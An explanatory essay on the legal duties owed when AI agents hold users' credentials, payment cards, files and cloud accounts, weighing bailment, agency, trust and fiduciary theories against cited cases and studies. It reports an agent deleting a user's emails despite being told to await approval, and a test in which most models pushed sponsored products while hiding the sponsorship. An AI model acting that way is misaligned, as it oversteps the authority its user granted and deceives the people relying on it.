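# Duties of AI agents that hold custody of their users' assets and resources

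## How an AI agent comes to hold other people's assets

An AI agent is a language model joined to software tools, a memory and a control loop so that it can carry out a task in many steps, such as reading a message, comparing prices, placing an order and filing the receipt. Unlike a chatbot, which only returns text, an agent takes actions, and most useful actions need access to something that belongs to its user. Custody means practical power to use, move, destroy or withhold someone else's asset. People who connect an agent to a mailbox or a bank card hand over a good deal of that power, often in a few minutes and seldom with custody in mind. Warehouse keepers, escrow companies and trustees have long held other people's property, and courts have worked out what they owe the owners. The law is much less settled for software agents and the companies that run them.

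Suppose a small shop sells lamps over the counter and through its own website. The owner is short of time and signs up for an agent to deal with suppliers, reorder stock, keep the books and run the website. To do this, the agent gets the login to the shop's email account, a payment card with a limit of $1,000 a month, a folder of business records, and the account the shop uses to rent its cloud server.

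### Four kinds of holding

The email login is a credential, which is data that a computer system accepts as proof of identity or authority, such as a password, an access token or a private key. A credential is valuable mainly for the access it gives. This one lets the agent read, send and delete the shop's mail. It probably also lets the agent take control of other accounts that the owner never meant to share, because many online services send password-reset links by email.

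The card gives the agent power over funds, though no money has moved to the agent yet. The agent can spend up to $1,000 a month paying suppliers, and it could pay the wrong one. *SoK* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of security in commerce run by agents, uses "digital wallet" as an umbrella term for cryptocurrency wallets, accounts in which a company stores value for the customer, and "delegated payment credentials". The shop's card is a delegated payment credential.

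Files are the third kind of asset. The folder contains invoices, tax records and a list of customers with their home addresses, and the agent can read, alter, delete or send any of them. Copying a file leaves the original in place, so the owner may not notice a leak.

The cloud account is infrastructure, and the agent can use it to restart the website, wipe the disks that store the order history, change who can log in, or rent fifty more machines at the shop's expense.

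Which of these an agent holds depends on its tools. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) sorts 177,436 publicly available tools into perception tools, which read data, reasoning tools, which analyse it, and action tools, which change something outside the model. The same language model can be harmless with perception tools and dangerous with action tools. Stein also points out that ChatGPT can reach a user's Google Drive through a dedicated Drive tool, through a browser plus the Google login, or through a tool that runs code plus the right access tokens. If the shop has opened all three routes to its folder and closes one, the agent can still reach the folder through the other two.

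Genasci Smith, Wu and King (2026) find in *Designing Loyalty*, a Stanford University policy brief, that users routinely give agents far broader access than any single task needs. They list login credentials, financial and health records, message histories and live control of a computer among the things agents may ask for. Users grant broad access because an agent with more data and more accounts is more useful.

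### Degrees of control

In cautious arrangements, the agent prepares each action and the owner approves it. *The Mills Review* (Mills, 2026), a report for the UK's Financial Conduct Authority, describes five roles for the human, from the operator, who uses AI as a tool, to the observer, who sets limits in advance and watches the results. The approver is the fourth. Mao and colleagues use a four-step scale, from agents that only advise to agents that manage money with no human check on individual transactions.

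Scales like these describe how much the person takes part, but not what the agent could do without asking. That depends on where the approval check sits. If the bank releases a payment only after the owner confirms it in the bank's own app, the agent can't pay without approval. But an agent that has the full card details and has only been instructed to ask first could pay without asking. Genasci Smith and colleagues recount that in February 2026, an AI security researcher at Meta reported that her agent had deleted emails from her inbox after she told it to recommend deletions and wait for her approval. The agent, which ran on the popular open-source framework OpenClaw, was evidently able to delete emails with or without her consent.

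A scoped token is a firmer check on an agent because the service provider enforces it. The token is a credential limited to certain actions, amounts, resources or times, and the owner can cancel it without changing the main login. The usual way to issue one is through a standard called OAuth. When the owner connects the agent to a mailbox, for example, the email company's own login page lists the permissions the agent wants. The owner agrees to them and signs in on that page, so the agent never sees the password. The email company then issues the token, a long string of characters, to the agent's software, which attaches it to every request. The company refuses any request that falls outside the permissions.

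The shop's card follows the same principle, since the card issuer declines any payment above the limit, whatever the agent has concluded. Davidovic and Tourpe (2026), in *How Agentic AI Will Reshape Payments*, a note from the International Monetary Fund, recommend this division for payments generally. Because language models can give different answers to the same input, they recommend using the models to search and plan, and leaving authorization and settlement to fixed rules. This is a design principle, and they do not claim that all existing systems follow it. Practice varies. Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard in which authorization is still optional, according to Genasci Smith and colleagues.

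Scoping an agent's access limits the possible loss but doesn't improve the agent's judgement within the permitted range. A token that lets the agent read and send mail also lets it send the customer list to a stranger, and a $1,000 monthly cap still allows a $1,000 mistake every month.

With a stored password, the agent logs in as the owner. The service treats the agent as the owner, so it cannot refuse a request that goes beyond what the owner delegated. Genasci Smith and colleagues add that courts and regulators then lack a record that ties a harmful action to the party responsible. The agent may also be able to change the password and lock the shop out. The shop can still appeal to the email company, which can verify who the customer is and restore the account.

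No such company is involved when an agent holds a private key, the secret number that signs transactions from a cryptocurrency wallet. The network accepts any transfer that carries a valid signature. Romandini, Mazzocca and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, an earlier survey of agents for blockchains, observe that tasks such as automated trading often require access to the user's private keys. Suppose the lamp shop starts to take payment in digital dollars. If the owner and the agent both have the key, either can empty the wallet. If only the agent has it, the owner can neither move the money nor stop the agent from moving it. In a milder arrangement, which Mao and colleagues call delegated signing authority, the agent can have transactions signed without directly controlling the key.

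*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of the two fields, says that a wallet lets an agent transact without human approval, but system administrators can still shut down the servers on which the agent runs. Even when the agent alone holds the key, then, whoever operates those servers shares control and may also be able to copy the key.

### Power, ownership and the parties

None of these steps makes the agent an owner. The money behind the card is still the shop's to spend after the card number enters the agent's memory, just as a car still belongs to its owner while a parking attendant has the keys. But computer systems don't check who owns an asset. The mail server checks a password and the blockchain checks a signature, so an agent with valid credentials can move an asset against the owner's wishes.

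*The Web4 Agent Economy* (Jin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined a public blockchain registry in which developers register their agents. One party may create and own an agent's registered identity while a separate wallet carries out its transactions, so looking up the owner does not necessarily identify the wallet that spends.

The shop owns some of its assets only in a loose sense. It rents its server and receives its mailbox as a service, so these assets are largely rights against the companies that supply them. The agent's power extends to those rights too.

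Several parties stand around the shop and its agent:

- The user is the shop, whose assets are at stake and whose instructions count.
- The provider builds or operates the agent and offers it to users.
- The model developer trains the language model inside the agent. It may be the same company as the provider or a different one.
- Outside services are the email company, the card issuer, the cloud host and, where there is cryptocurrency, the operator of the wallet.
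- Third parties include the suppliers whom the agent pays and the customers whose addresses sit in the folder. Those customers never chose the agent and may not know that it exists.

Gong (2026), in *Agent-to-Agent Finance*, describes a chain of delegation. A firm delegates to an agent, the agent relies on a model, a data supplier and a wallet operator, and each of those relies on software that others control. When an owner instructs an agent to order lampshades, for example, the provider's software passes the instruction to the developer's model, the model picks a supplier, and the card issuer pays. The password or token often stays on the provider's computers throughout, and the model may do no more than output requests to use a tool. In that case, saying that the agent holds the shop's login means that the provider stores the login and the model determines when it is used.

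Custody arrangements vary. *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* (Ling, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes platforms that keep custody of the wallets of all their users' agents and top them up from a single treasury. A shop owner who runs OpenClaw on the shop's own computer, however, may have no provider. Who is responsible for a loss in each case is disputed.

### How widely agents hold such power

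Stein counted 47 public tool servers (small programs that offer tools to agents) that could make payments in January 2025, and 1,578 in February 2026. Over roughly the same period, action tools rose from 27% to 65% of all tool downloads. A download does not prove that an agent used the tool, but the shift toward action tools is clear enough.

Evidence of use is weaker. Jin and colleagues traced 605 wallets linked to a sample of registered agents, using the owner's wallet where the registry listed no separate one, and found that 445 had sent at least one transaction between January 1 and August 1, 2026. Raw payment counts are less reliable evidence. Ling and colleagues studied x402, a protocol through which software pays for web services in digital dollars, and found 136.7 million payments on one blockchain in the 280 days to June 23, 2026, totaling $44.1 million, or about 32 cents each. About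 21% of the payments were fictitious, with the money returning to the same wallet or moving in a closed loop, and another 64% stayed within clusters of linked wallets. The researchers could trace only about $188,000 to a named service. These figures are consistent with Davidovic and Tourpe's description, in April 2026, of the adoption of agents in payments as early and still limited.

Households are cautious as well. In a survey of 5,026 British account holders for Mills in April 2026, 30% said they would use AI that acts on their finances with permission, and 20% said they would let it act on its own within goals set in advance. But among people who used AI for personal finance, one in five reported having already uploaded personal data or documents such as bank statements.

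### Four older arrangements

Long before software agents existed, the law had several ways to describe a person who holds or handles someone else's property, and four of them matter most for the shop.

Legal agency arises when one person agrees to act on behalf of another, the principal, and under the principal's control. For example, an employee whom a shop sends out to buy stock is a legal agent. The agent's best-known duty is loyalty, which means that within the task it must put the principal's interests ahead of its own. Lawyers call this kind of duty fiduciary. An AI agent is not by itself a legal agent, because the law treats software as an instrument of the person who uses it, as Genasci Smith and colleagues explain.

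In a trust, a trustee takes legal title to property and has a strict duty to manage it solely for the benefit of someone else, the beneficiary. Winston Ma, who teaches at New York University's law school, argued in Bloomberg Government's *OpenClaw Raises Questions on AI Agents Acting as Trustees* (2026) that agents which run continuously on standing authority resemble trustees more than ordinary agents. The comparison captures how much discretion such an agent has, but it fails on property, as Ma concedes, because an AI agent has no legal personhood and holds no title to anything.

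In escrow, a third party holds money or documents for two others, as when an escrow company keeps a buyer's deposit until a house sale closes. The holder's defining duty is to release them only when the agreed conditions are met. The Agent Commerce Protocol, a payment system for AI agents described by Mao and colleagues, holds both the payment and the finished work in escrow while a separate evaluator agent judges whether the work meets the terms. A compromised evaluator could release the money wrongly, so the safeguard depends on the software that applies the condition.

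Bailment is the simplest of the four and probably the closest to what the shop's owner has in mind. One party, the bailee, takes possession of a thing that still belongs to another, the bailor, as when a cleaner takes in a customer's coat. The bailee must take care of the thing and return it. The folder of records looks much like something left with a bailee for a purpose, though lawyers disagree about whether bailment can cover things with no physical form.

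## Whether files, accounts and tokens can be held in bailment

A bailee owes a duty of care because it holds the thing, even if it promised nothing. If the lamp shop's folder is held in bailment, whoever holds it must take care of it even if the contract never mentions care. Otherwise, the shop depends mostly on what the provider promised, which may be very little.

### What bailment requires

A bailment exists when one person, the bailee, takes possession of a thing and consents to hold it while it still belongs to someone else. The Law Commission, the official body that recommends law reform in England and Wales, defines bailment in much this way in *Digital Assets* (2023), but adds that the thing must be "possessable". In *Krupa v. TIC Int'l Corp* (2023), the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Indiana said that Indiana law requires the owner to deliver personal property into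 the bailee's exclusive possession and the bailee to accept it, though acceptance needs no express contract.

*Yes, You Are My Data's Keeper* (Law Journal Newsletters, 2023) explains that the details of bailment law vary from state to state, as does whether a claim belongs to contract law or to tort, the law of civil wrongs. A contract can create or shape a bailment, but the property scholar Henry Smith insists in *Smith on Newman on Bailments* (2016) that the two are distinct.

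Consent is usually easy to find online, because the owner clicks to connect a folder and the provider's software accepts the connection. But a bailee who accepts a thing doesn't necessarily accept everything that comes with it. *Capturing Intangibles in a Property Restatement* (Newman and Smith, 2024) gives the example of a garage that takes in a salesperson's car but does not possess the bag of samples in the trunk unless somebody tells an attendant about it. A tax password buried in an old email, which the agent can read along with the rest of the mailbox, seems similar to the bag.

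Continuing ownership requires that the thing be property, and courts have doubted that some digital holdings are. Possession is a bigger obstacle to bailment. Newman and Smith are both drafting the American Law Institute's new restatement of property law, a summary meant to guide courts. Under the current draft, a person possesses a "physical thing" by gaining effective control of it and showing an intent to keep others out.

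Most AI agents share control of what they handle, which makes bailment doubtful whether or not the thing is physical. The court in *Krupa* noted that the word "exclusive" separates a bailment from a lease or from shared control. The shop's owner can still open the folder, read the mail and restart the server while the agent is connected. A cleaner with a key to the shop does not become the bailee of the lamps, and an agent with a login is probably in a similar position. The company that stores the folder on its own servers is a more plausible bailee than an agent that has access to it.

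### D'Onfro's case for bailment in the cloud

D'Onfro (2022), in *The New Bailments*, argues that cloud storage can create a bailment. Families that once kept photographs in scrapbooks now leave them with Apple, and businesses that once had file cabinets use Amazon's servers. In D'Onfro's view, the expectations and incentives have not changed, and people who entrust property to someone else still expect that person to keep it reasonably safe. If these belongings were tangible, bailment would govern the relationship.

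D'Onfro describes bailment as a mandatory relationship. It forms when one party entrusts property to another, and the bailee then owes a duty of care and may be liable for failing to return the property. The parties can adjust this duty by contract, for example by agreeing on how the bailee will store the goods, but they can't disclaim it entirely. If these rules apply to files, a storage company can't disclaim all responsibility for what its customers store with it.

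Most of the 58 cloud storage contracts that D'Onfro collected included general disclaimers of any liability for lost data. If cloud storage is a bailment, some of these terms are unenforceable, or enforceable only after a judge has looked closely at the facts. *Contracts for Clouds*, a 2010 survey of cloud providers' terms, found that Amazon, GoGrid and Microsoft promised "best efforts" to preserve customers' data but disclaimed responsibility for it. Some providers, including ADrive and Apple, told customers to make separate backups, although many of those customers were using the service as their backup.

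Courts have had few chances to rule on whether files, accounts and tokens can be held in bailment. D'Onfro attributes this to the decline of litigation, the rise of arbitration, the rules that send many disputes to federal court, and the dominance of contracts. She does not take the scarcity of rulings as evidence against bailment.

The premise about expectations supports a duty of care, but it doesn't show that the duty must be a bailee's. Negligence law could protect the same expectation without settling whether a file can be possessed. Bailment would add the limit on disclaimers, so D'Onfro's conclusion depends more on the relationship being mandatory than on a server's similarity to a warehouse.

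### Newman's reply

Newman (2024), in *Getting Possessive About Data*, shares some of D'Onfro's concerns and accepts that a digital file is enough of a "thing" to be an object of property rights. Newman objects that people can use data without having it exclusively, while the rules of possession assume that they cannot. Newman does not object to the lack of physical form in itself.

Newman and Smith reason that two people can't usually use one hammer at the same time, so whoever has it also keeps others from using it. As its gatekeeper, that person decides where it goes and who may touch it, so it is fair to presume them responsible for any harm to it. An owner who lends the hammer has to explain only what the loan is for, because the borrower's duties follow from holding it.

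This reasoning fails for files. Newman and Smith distinguish a file, which is the information, from an instance, which is one physical copy on a disk or server. An instance may be one of a dozen backups or the only copy of an irreplaceable dataset, and the holder cannot tell which by examining it. The holder of an instance does not control what happens to the file as a whole, so the law cannot presume that the holder is the file's gatekeeper.

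They also worry about the effect on strangers, because property rights bind people who never dealt with the owner. If possessing a file meant having exclusive control of it, any unauthorized copying could become a property wrong, even copying that copyright law permits. They would therefore make only a modest change to conversion, the tort of taking or using another's property as if it were one's own. A person would convert a file only by cutting off all access to it, for instance by deleting what they know is the only copy. Some American decisions are already consistent with this rule. In 2005, a New York court found conversion where someone had copied a file that existed nowhere else and deleted the original, while an Arizona court found none where someone had only taken a copy of a customer list.

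Newman's reply is convincing about strangers, and it explains why bailment suits losses better than leaks. It is less convincing about a storage company that knowingly accepts a customer's only copy, because the company knows what it has and whose it is, and there is no other copy to confuse it with. Newman and Smith would say that parties in such close contact can settle their duties by contract, and they suggest that this "may be just fine". But the storage company normally writes the contract, which is D'Onfro's complaint. The two sides still disagree about whether the law should set a minimum standard of care that terms of service can't remove. A legislature could set one without declaring that anyone possesses a file.

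### The shop's holdings, one by one

A unit of cryptocurrency, which the Law Commission calls a crypto-token, is the best candidate for bailment. (The scoped tokens that give an agent access to a mailbox are different.) A&O Shearman's *Law Commission final report on digital assets* summarizes the Commission's analysis that crypto-tokens are rivalrous, meaning that one person's use of a token prevents another's. Once the network has recorded a transfer of a coin to a new address, for example, the old key can no longer spend it. Newman and Smith also regard some blockchain assets as easier cases than files, because a public ledger shows who has them.

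How exclusively the provider holds the coins in the shop's wallet depends on who has the key. If the provider has the only key, it controls the coins about as completely as a dry cleaner controls a customer's coat. If the shop has kept a copy, the provider's possession is not exclusive. An agent that can only ask a wallet company to sign transactions has less control than the provider has in either case, and the wallet company is more likely to be the bailee.

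Newman's objection applies fully to files, except where the holder has the only copy. In *The New Things*, Michels and Millard (2022) defend property rights in files under English law. They argue that a digital file is more than information because it exists as a distinct virtual object within a computer system's software. Courts could then give a file's owner remedies like those for a paper document. These remedies would help a shop whose provider refused to release its order history. They would help less if the shop's agent had sent its customer list to a stranger, because the shop would still have the list. Privacy law is better suited to that harm, which is a loss of confidentiality.

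A password is knowledge, so an owner who tells it to the agent still has it. Michels and Millard agree with the English rule that mere information is not property, which would exclude a password on its own. A slip of paper or a hardware device that carries the password is an ordinary object, and its owner can leave it with a bailee. Newman and Smith compare sole possession of an indispensable document with confiscating a car's keys, which gives effective possession of the car. An agent that resets the password and locks the owner out is in a similar position, but the owner never consented to the lockout, so it looks more like conversion than bailment.

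The cloud server account is a contractual right against the hosting company. Lawyers call such a right a thing in action because its holder asserts it through legal proceedings. It exists only to the extent that a legal system recognizes it. The bank balance behind the shop's card is also a thing in action, because it is a debt the bank owes the shop. An agent with access to either exercises the shop's rights on the shop's behalf, which is closer to agency than to bailment.

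The shop's domain name, which may be in the same cloud account, is harder to classify. Only the registered holder can direct its traffic, so control is exclusive and easy to observe. In 2001, a federal court in Pennsylvania refused to allow a conversion claim over a domain name, but in 2003 a federal appeals court applying California law allowed one over a name that someone had taken with forged records.

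### Possession and control in English law

English courts have long held that only physical things can be possessed. In 1885 Lord Justice Fry divided all personal property into things in possession and things in action, with no third kind. The House of Lords kept to that division in *OBG v Allan* (2007). Receivers acting in good faith under an invalid appointment had taken over a company's business, and the company sued them for converting its contracts. Liability for conversion is strict, so even an innocent person who deals with someone else's goods may have to pay for them, and the majority thought it too drastic to extend that rule to contractual rights. In *Your Response v Datateam* (2014), the Court of Appeal applied similar reasoning to data and refused to let a database manager withhold a publisher's electronic subscriber records over unpaid fees.

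The Law Commission did not regard physical form as strictly necessary. It had recommended that people should be able to possess electronic trade documents, such as bills of lading, because these have exactly the same legal function as their paper versions. For crypto-tokens it preferred to build on control, meaning the ability to use the thing and to allow or prevent others' access to it. It expected the resulting rules to differ, slightly or significantly, from those of bailment and conversion. However, Linklaters' *The Law Commission's final report on digital assets underscores the existing flexibility* highlights the conclusion that factual control, combined with intention, can create a property interest short of legal title.

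Parliament then addressed the narrower question of whether such things are property at all. The *Property (Digital Assets etc) Act 2025*, in force in England, Wales and Northern Ireland since December 2, 2025, has one operative section, under which a thing can be property even if it fits neither of Lord Justice Fry's two categories. The Act does not list the things that qualify or cover possession, bailment or custody.

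The High Court soon considered the effect of the 2025 Act in *Ping Fai Yuen v Fun Yung Li & Anor* (2026). The claimant had kept 2,323 bitcoin, worth between £160 million and £180 million during the case, in a wallet on a physical device. Anyone who knew a 24-word phrase could recreate the wallet elsewhere. He alleged that his estranged wife had secretly recorded the phrase and taken the coins, which she denied. The judge struck out the conversion claim. According to Solicitors Journal's *Ping Fai Yuen v Fun Yung Li*, the judge held that *OBG* was still binding and that the 2025 Act gave no reason to depart from it, although courts in Canada, New Zealand and several American states had extended conversion to digital property.

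2BR, the chambers of the claimant's counsel, reported that the claim for trespass to goods survived, while DLA Piper's *Conversion and Cryptoassets* (2026) reported that the court refused to extend trespass to cryptoassets. Both can be right, because the original claim alleged trespass to the physical wallet device and its recovery phrase, so it could survive without that extension. DLA Piper adds that owners can still bring claims based on their property rights.

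*Yuen* concerned an alleged theft, so it does not decide whether anyone can be a bailee of bitcoin. But an owner whose bailee wrongly refuses to return goods would normally sue in conversion, and in England that claim is now unavailable for bitcoin. According to Reed Smith's *English High Court rules on limits of tort law*, any change will most likely need a statute.

### American rulings on stolen data

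American courts have considered the bailment argument mostly in lawsuits over data breaches, and before 2023 they almost uniformly rejected it, according to Law Journal Newsletters. Weitz & Luxenberg, a plaintiffs' law firm, criticizes the courts' reasons, including that nobody had agreed to return the data and, in a 2012 case against Sony, that the company had not acted intentionally.

Judge Sweeney reached the opposite conclusion in *Krupa*. Hackers had allegedly taken the Social Security numbers of Rodney Krupa and 187,340 other people from a benefits administrator. Sweeney accepted bailment as the relevant law, reasoning that consumers entrust their data to firms and expect reasonable care in return. "Entrusting your stuff to others is a bailment," he wrote. This has common-sense appeal but is difficult to reconcile with Indiana's requirement of exclusive possession, because Krupa still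 had his Social Security number and could still use it.

Other judges have not followed *Krupa*. In *Johnson v. Nice Pak Products, Inc* (2024), the defendants argued in the same Indiana court that *Krupa* was contrary to state law. Judge Magnus-Stinson dismissed the bailment claim but let the negligence and implied contract claims proceed. A California federal judge dismissed another bailment claim as insufficiently pleaded, as Mealey's reported in *Suit Against Relocation Firm Over Data Breach Mostly Survives Dismissal Motion* (2025). A North Carolina federal judge did the same with one against a shoe retailer, according to Mealey's *Shoe Retailer Data Breach Plaintiffs Sufficiently Allege Standing, Judge Rules* (2026).

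The trend is clear, but these cases are a poor test of D'Onfro's argument. The plaintiffs were employees and customers whose details a business had collected for its own purposes. None had deposited files for safekeeping and expected them back, which is what the lamp shop does with its records.

### Duties that remain without bailment

Users who cannot rely on bailment may turn to contract, but its protection depends on the terms. *Philadelphia Casino Data Breach* (Data Privacy + Security Insider, 2026) describes a lawsuit in which the plaintiffs argued that a casino had made an implied promise to protect their data. The claim failed because they had alleged an expectation of security rather than an agreement, and because the casino's privacy policy disclaimed any guarantee of security. A contract also binds only its parties. Michels and Millard point out that when a software provider stores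 its customers' files with another company and then becomes insolvent, the customers typically have no contract with the storage company that would let them demand their files.

A negligence claim doesn't require a contract or property that can be possessed. In *Nice Pak*, the judge observed that nobody would doubt an employer's negligence if it left its staff's Social Security numbers in an unlocked box on the sidewalk. But plaintiffs must prove that the carelessness caused their loss. *Standing Found, But Negligence Fails* (Inside Class Actions, 2026) describes a claim that a Michigan federal court dismissed in May 2026 because the plaintiffs had not adequately alleged causation. Many defendants also invoke the economic loss rule, which can bar negligence claims for purely financial harm. That rule could matter a good deal to a shop whose agent has paid the wrong supplier.

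A trust offers more protection, where one exists. The Law Commission reserves the word "custody" for arrangements in which users keep legal or equitable title to what the company holds for them. If the company becomes insolvent, its creditors ordinarily cannot claim those assets. If users keep neither kind of title, they have only a personal claim for equivalent assets and rank with the company's other unsecured creditors. A trust can also cover crypto-tokens and contractual rights that fit badly into bailment, because it does not require anyone to possess a physical thing.

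People who write contracts and build software can also use bailment as a model, whatever the courts decide. LaRosa (2019), in *New Legal Problems, Old Legal Solutions*, proposed it as the baseline standard of care for electronic data that one side in a lawsuit receives from the other. Providers of AI agents could adopt it too. Newman and Smith consider it crucial that a bailee knows what the bailment is for, so a provider could record, for each folder or credential it accepts, who handed it over, for what task and until when, and promise in its contract to take care of it on those terms. The lamp shop could then enforce that promise without having to persuade a judge that a folder can be held in bailment like a physical object.

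## Who owes the duties when the holder is software

A promise to take care of the lamp shop's folder is worth something only if the shop can sue whoever made it. An AI agent can't own property, sign a contract or be sued. If the shop's agent sends $900 to the wrong supplier, the shop has to find a person or company that is liable for the loss.

Air Canada once tried to avoid this conclusion. In 2022 its chatbot wrongly told a customer that a discount was available, and the airline refused to honor it. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2026) recounts that the airline denied liability for information from "one of its agents, servants, or representatives". A tribunal in British Columbia rejected that defense in 2024. The case was fairly simple because the airline used the chatbot for its own business. The lamp shop's agent is meant to work for the shop, but another company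 runs it, and a third may have trained the model.

Developers also train models to follow rules, such as asking before they spend money. This training may well prevent more losses than lawsuits do. But only a person or company can owe a legal duty, so no court will enforce these rules against a model or make it pay compensation for breaking them.

### Consent and control in agency law

Legal agency requires consent from both sides. Under § 1.01 of the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), a summary of the law that American courts widely treat as authoritative, the principal must show a wish to be represented, and the agent must agree to act under the principal's control. The shop's owner consents by connecting the mailbox and telling the software to reorder stock. The software can't consent as an agent because only a person can be a legal agent, as Powell points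 out in an article on legal personhood for computer systems.

It matters a good deal whether someone other than the software has consented to act as the user's agent, because a legal agent's duties are close to what an owner would want from a custodian. Under the Restatement, a legal agent must act loyally and must not use the principal's property or confidential information for its own purposes or a third party's. It must stay within its authority, obey lawful instructions and account for the principal's property. It may not accept a benefit from a supplier for sending the supplier business, unless the principal consents after learning the material facts. That consent must cover a specific act, or a type of act that the principal could expect in the ordinary course. A general clause allowing the provider to earn commissions might therefore not be enough.

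Some of the rules depend on the agent having a mind. A legal agent has actual authority for an act if it reasonably believes, from what the principal has communicated, that the principal wants it done. Suppose the shop's owner writes "get plenty of lampshades before the holidays" and the software orders four thousand. A court can't sensibly ask what the software believed, so it would probably have to ask how a reasonable person would have understood the message, or else treat the order as the owner's own.

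The provider is a better candidate than the software, because a company can consent. Stern and Greenwood conclude in *From Fine Print to Machine Code* that a company offering an agent that makes purchases may be its customer's legal agent, even though the software is not. A court would consider, among other things, how the customer set up the software and which terms the customer accepted. It might also find that the customer ratified an unauthorized purchase by approving it afterward. For example, a customer who kept the goods and resold them would have trouble arguing that nobody had authorized the order.

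Under agency law, a legal agent that appoints a subagent is responsible to the principal for the subagent's conduct. If the provider were the shop's legal agent and the model developer were the provider's subagent, the shop could hold the provider responsible for the developer's conduct as well as its own. But a subagent also has to consent, and a developer that sells general access to its model would probably deny having agreed to act for the lamp shop.

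In August 2026, the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, considered who accesses a website when an AI agent acts for a user. Amazon had sued Perplexity, whose browser assistant shops on Amazon for its users, under the main American anti-hacking statute. A district court ordered Perplexity to stop, but the Ninth Circuit vacated the order. Wu (2026) explains in *Agentic AI Deserves a Presumption of Authorization* that the appeals court saw the user as the one who accesses Amazon's computers, "with the help of the Assistant", because the assistant works through the browser on the user's own machine. The court left open whether a provider with more control over its agent might be the one accessing them.

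Wu considers the location of the software a poor test, since providers increasingly run agents on their own servers, and would instead ask whose task the agent was carrying out. On this view, the provider, rather than the code, can hold delegated authority, and it exceeds that authority when it uses the customer's login for its own projects. The argument is about access to websites and doesn't settle what a provider owes its users, but it shows how a court could use agency law without treating software as a person.

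### The case against applying agency law

In *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents*, Cheong, Hua and colleagues see three obstacles to treating AI agents as legal agents: the relationship has no clear parties, the software cannot fulfill a legal agent's duties, and the penalties that keep human agents honest have no effect on software.

Agency law assumes one principal and one agent, and in large organizations it treats each link in the chain as such a pair. But several companies steer an AI agent at once, partly through instructions that the user never sees, and the user has no contract with most of them. A shop owner might ask for the cheapest supplier while the provider's hidden instructions tell the agent to favor a business partner. Cheong and colleagues cite a 2026 test of 23 language models in which most recommended sponsored products over cheaper equivalents and concealed the sponsorship.

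This obstacle seems less serious if the provider, rather than the software, is treated as the legal agent. A real estate broker may also earn more by steering a client toward one house, and the law forbids undisclosed conflicts of interest but still treats the broker as having a client. The obstacle is greater where no single company provides the agent, as when an owner runs open-source software at home with one company's model and other companies' tools.

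Cheong and colleagues then test the software against four of a legal agent's duties. It fails the duty of loyalty because its training and hidden instructions can serve the provider's interests. The duty to disclose material facts assumes that agents know what they are doing and why, but a model's explanation of its reasoning may not match how it reached its answer. Models also cannot forecast their own costs. In one study that Cheong and colleagues cite, the amount of text a model processed, which largely determines the bill, varied by up to 30 times between runs of the same coding task. Models fail the duty of obedience both by missing lawful instructions and by following harmful ones.

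The duty of care is also hard to apply to AI agents. Courts know roughly what a competent broker does from licensing exams, professional codes, insurance and a long line of malpractice cases, but nothing similar exists for AI agents. A benchmark score shows that a model can do a task under certain conditions, but a judge can't use it to decide how careful an agent should be with a customer's bank card.

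Some of this evidence will age quickly, and Cheong and colleagues acknowledge that the failures may look different within a year. The argument also has a gap, because an incompetent bookkeeper still owes a duty of care and breaches it. Because AI agents are unreliable, they would make poor legal agents, but that is no reason to think the companies offering them owe nothing.

The point about penalties is harder to answer. People who handle other people's money know that they could lose their savings, their reputation or their freedom, but software has none of these to lose. The natural response is to make a company pay instead, as the doctrine of *respondeat superior* makes an employer liable when an employee injures someone while acting within the scope of employment. The Restatement excludes from that scope an independent course of conduct that the employee does not intend to serve any purpose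 of the employer. Courts have had to decide, for example, whether drunkenness on the job falls within the scope, and the answer can differ between sailors and truck drivers. These tests deal with human conduct such as drinking and private errands, so they give little guidance when an agent does something its provider never expected.

Cheong and colleagues keep the idea behind the doctrine that liability should fall on whoever can best manage the risk. They suggest statutes that divide duties among several companies, much as American law already does for investment advisers, brokers and custodians. They also suggest shifting the burden of proof to the defendant when the defendant controls the evidence. They do not want the software itself to be loyal only to its user, because an agent that ignored its provider's safety rules to please a customer could be dangerous.

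### Duties that arise from marketing and conduct

In *AI Fiduciaries and the Law*, Marks first considers the company that offers the AI system. More than a decade ago, the law professors Jack Balkin and Jonathan Zittrain proposed treating digital platforms as fiduciaries for their users' information, but the idea never took hold in law. Marks thinks it failed because platforms have no defined purpose, receive no meaningful delegation from their users, and don't depend on the kind of trust that leaves a user vulnerable. By marketing AI systems as advisers, therapists and agents, companies now cultivate the purpose, delegation and trust that platforms lacked.

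Whether a fiduciary duty exists would depend on how a company markets and designs a system, how the system presents itself in conversation, and how people actually rely on it. Marks regards the idea that a product's own words can help create the duty as new. The duty would fall on the deployer, the company that put the system in front of the user, which in the lamp shop's case is the provider. The provider would owe loyalty, care and confidentiality, but only within the scope of what the system undertook to do.

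Suppose a provider advertises "a bookkeeper you can trust with the company card", and its agent assures a shop owner that it will guard the tax records. A court that followed Marks would probably find fiduciary duties covering both the card and the records. The owner would have a much weaker case if they had instead pasted a password, unasked, into a general chatbot that had never claimed to look after anything.

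This approach avoids much of Cheong and colleagues' objection. The company can consent and can lose money in a lawsuit, so it doesn't matter that the software can do neither. The shop also knows whom to sue before it has worked out which company's contribution caused the loss, though it must still prove its case. Marks believes courts can take this approach with their existing methods and without new legislation, but judges have mostly been cautious about extending bailment to data.

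The two papers conflict over disclaimers. Cheong and colleagues urge builders to state plainly that an AI agent is not a fiduciary and owes its user no loyalty. Marks would not let companies cancel fiduciary duties through boilerplate terms, since they could then win customers' trust and escape the responsibility that comes with it. The difference may be smaller in practice. Unlike a sentence deep in the terms of service that contradicts the advertising, a clear notice beside the button that connects a bank account changes what customers expect, and therefore how far they rely on the agent.

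Genasci Smith and colleagues prefer to settle the question through legislation and regulation. They propose classifying both the company that trains the model and the company that offers the agent as fiduciaries, particularly where the stakes are high. Their proposal would extend duties further up the supply chain than Marks does, but it would need action from Congress, federal regulators and technical standards bodies.

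*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) makes a more radical proposal, the "A-corp", a legal entity that humans own and AI systems run. It could hold property, make contracts and go to court in its own name. Each of its acts would need a digital certificate, so an injured person could trace a payment to a particular A-corp and its owners. Arbel and colleagues expect the AI managers to avoid causing harm because damages would use up resources they need for their own goals. The lamp shop could recover no more than the A-corp owned unless the owners were also liable, which Arbel and colleagues would allow where the owners could reasonably have prevented the harm.

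### Negligence and the Singapore working group

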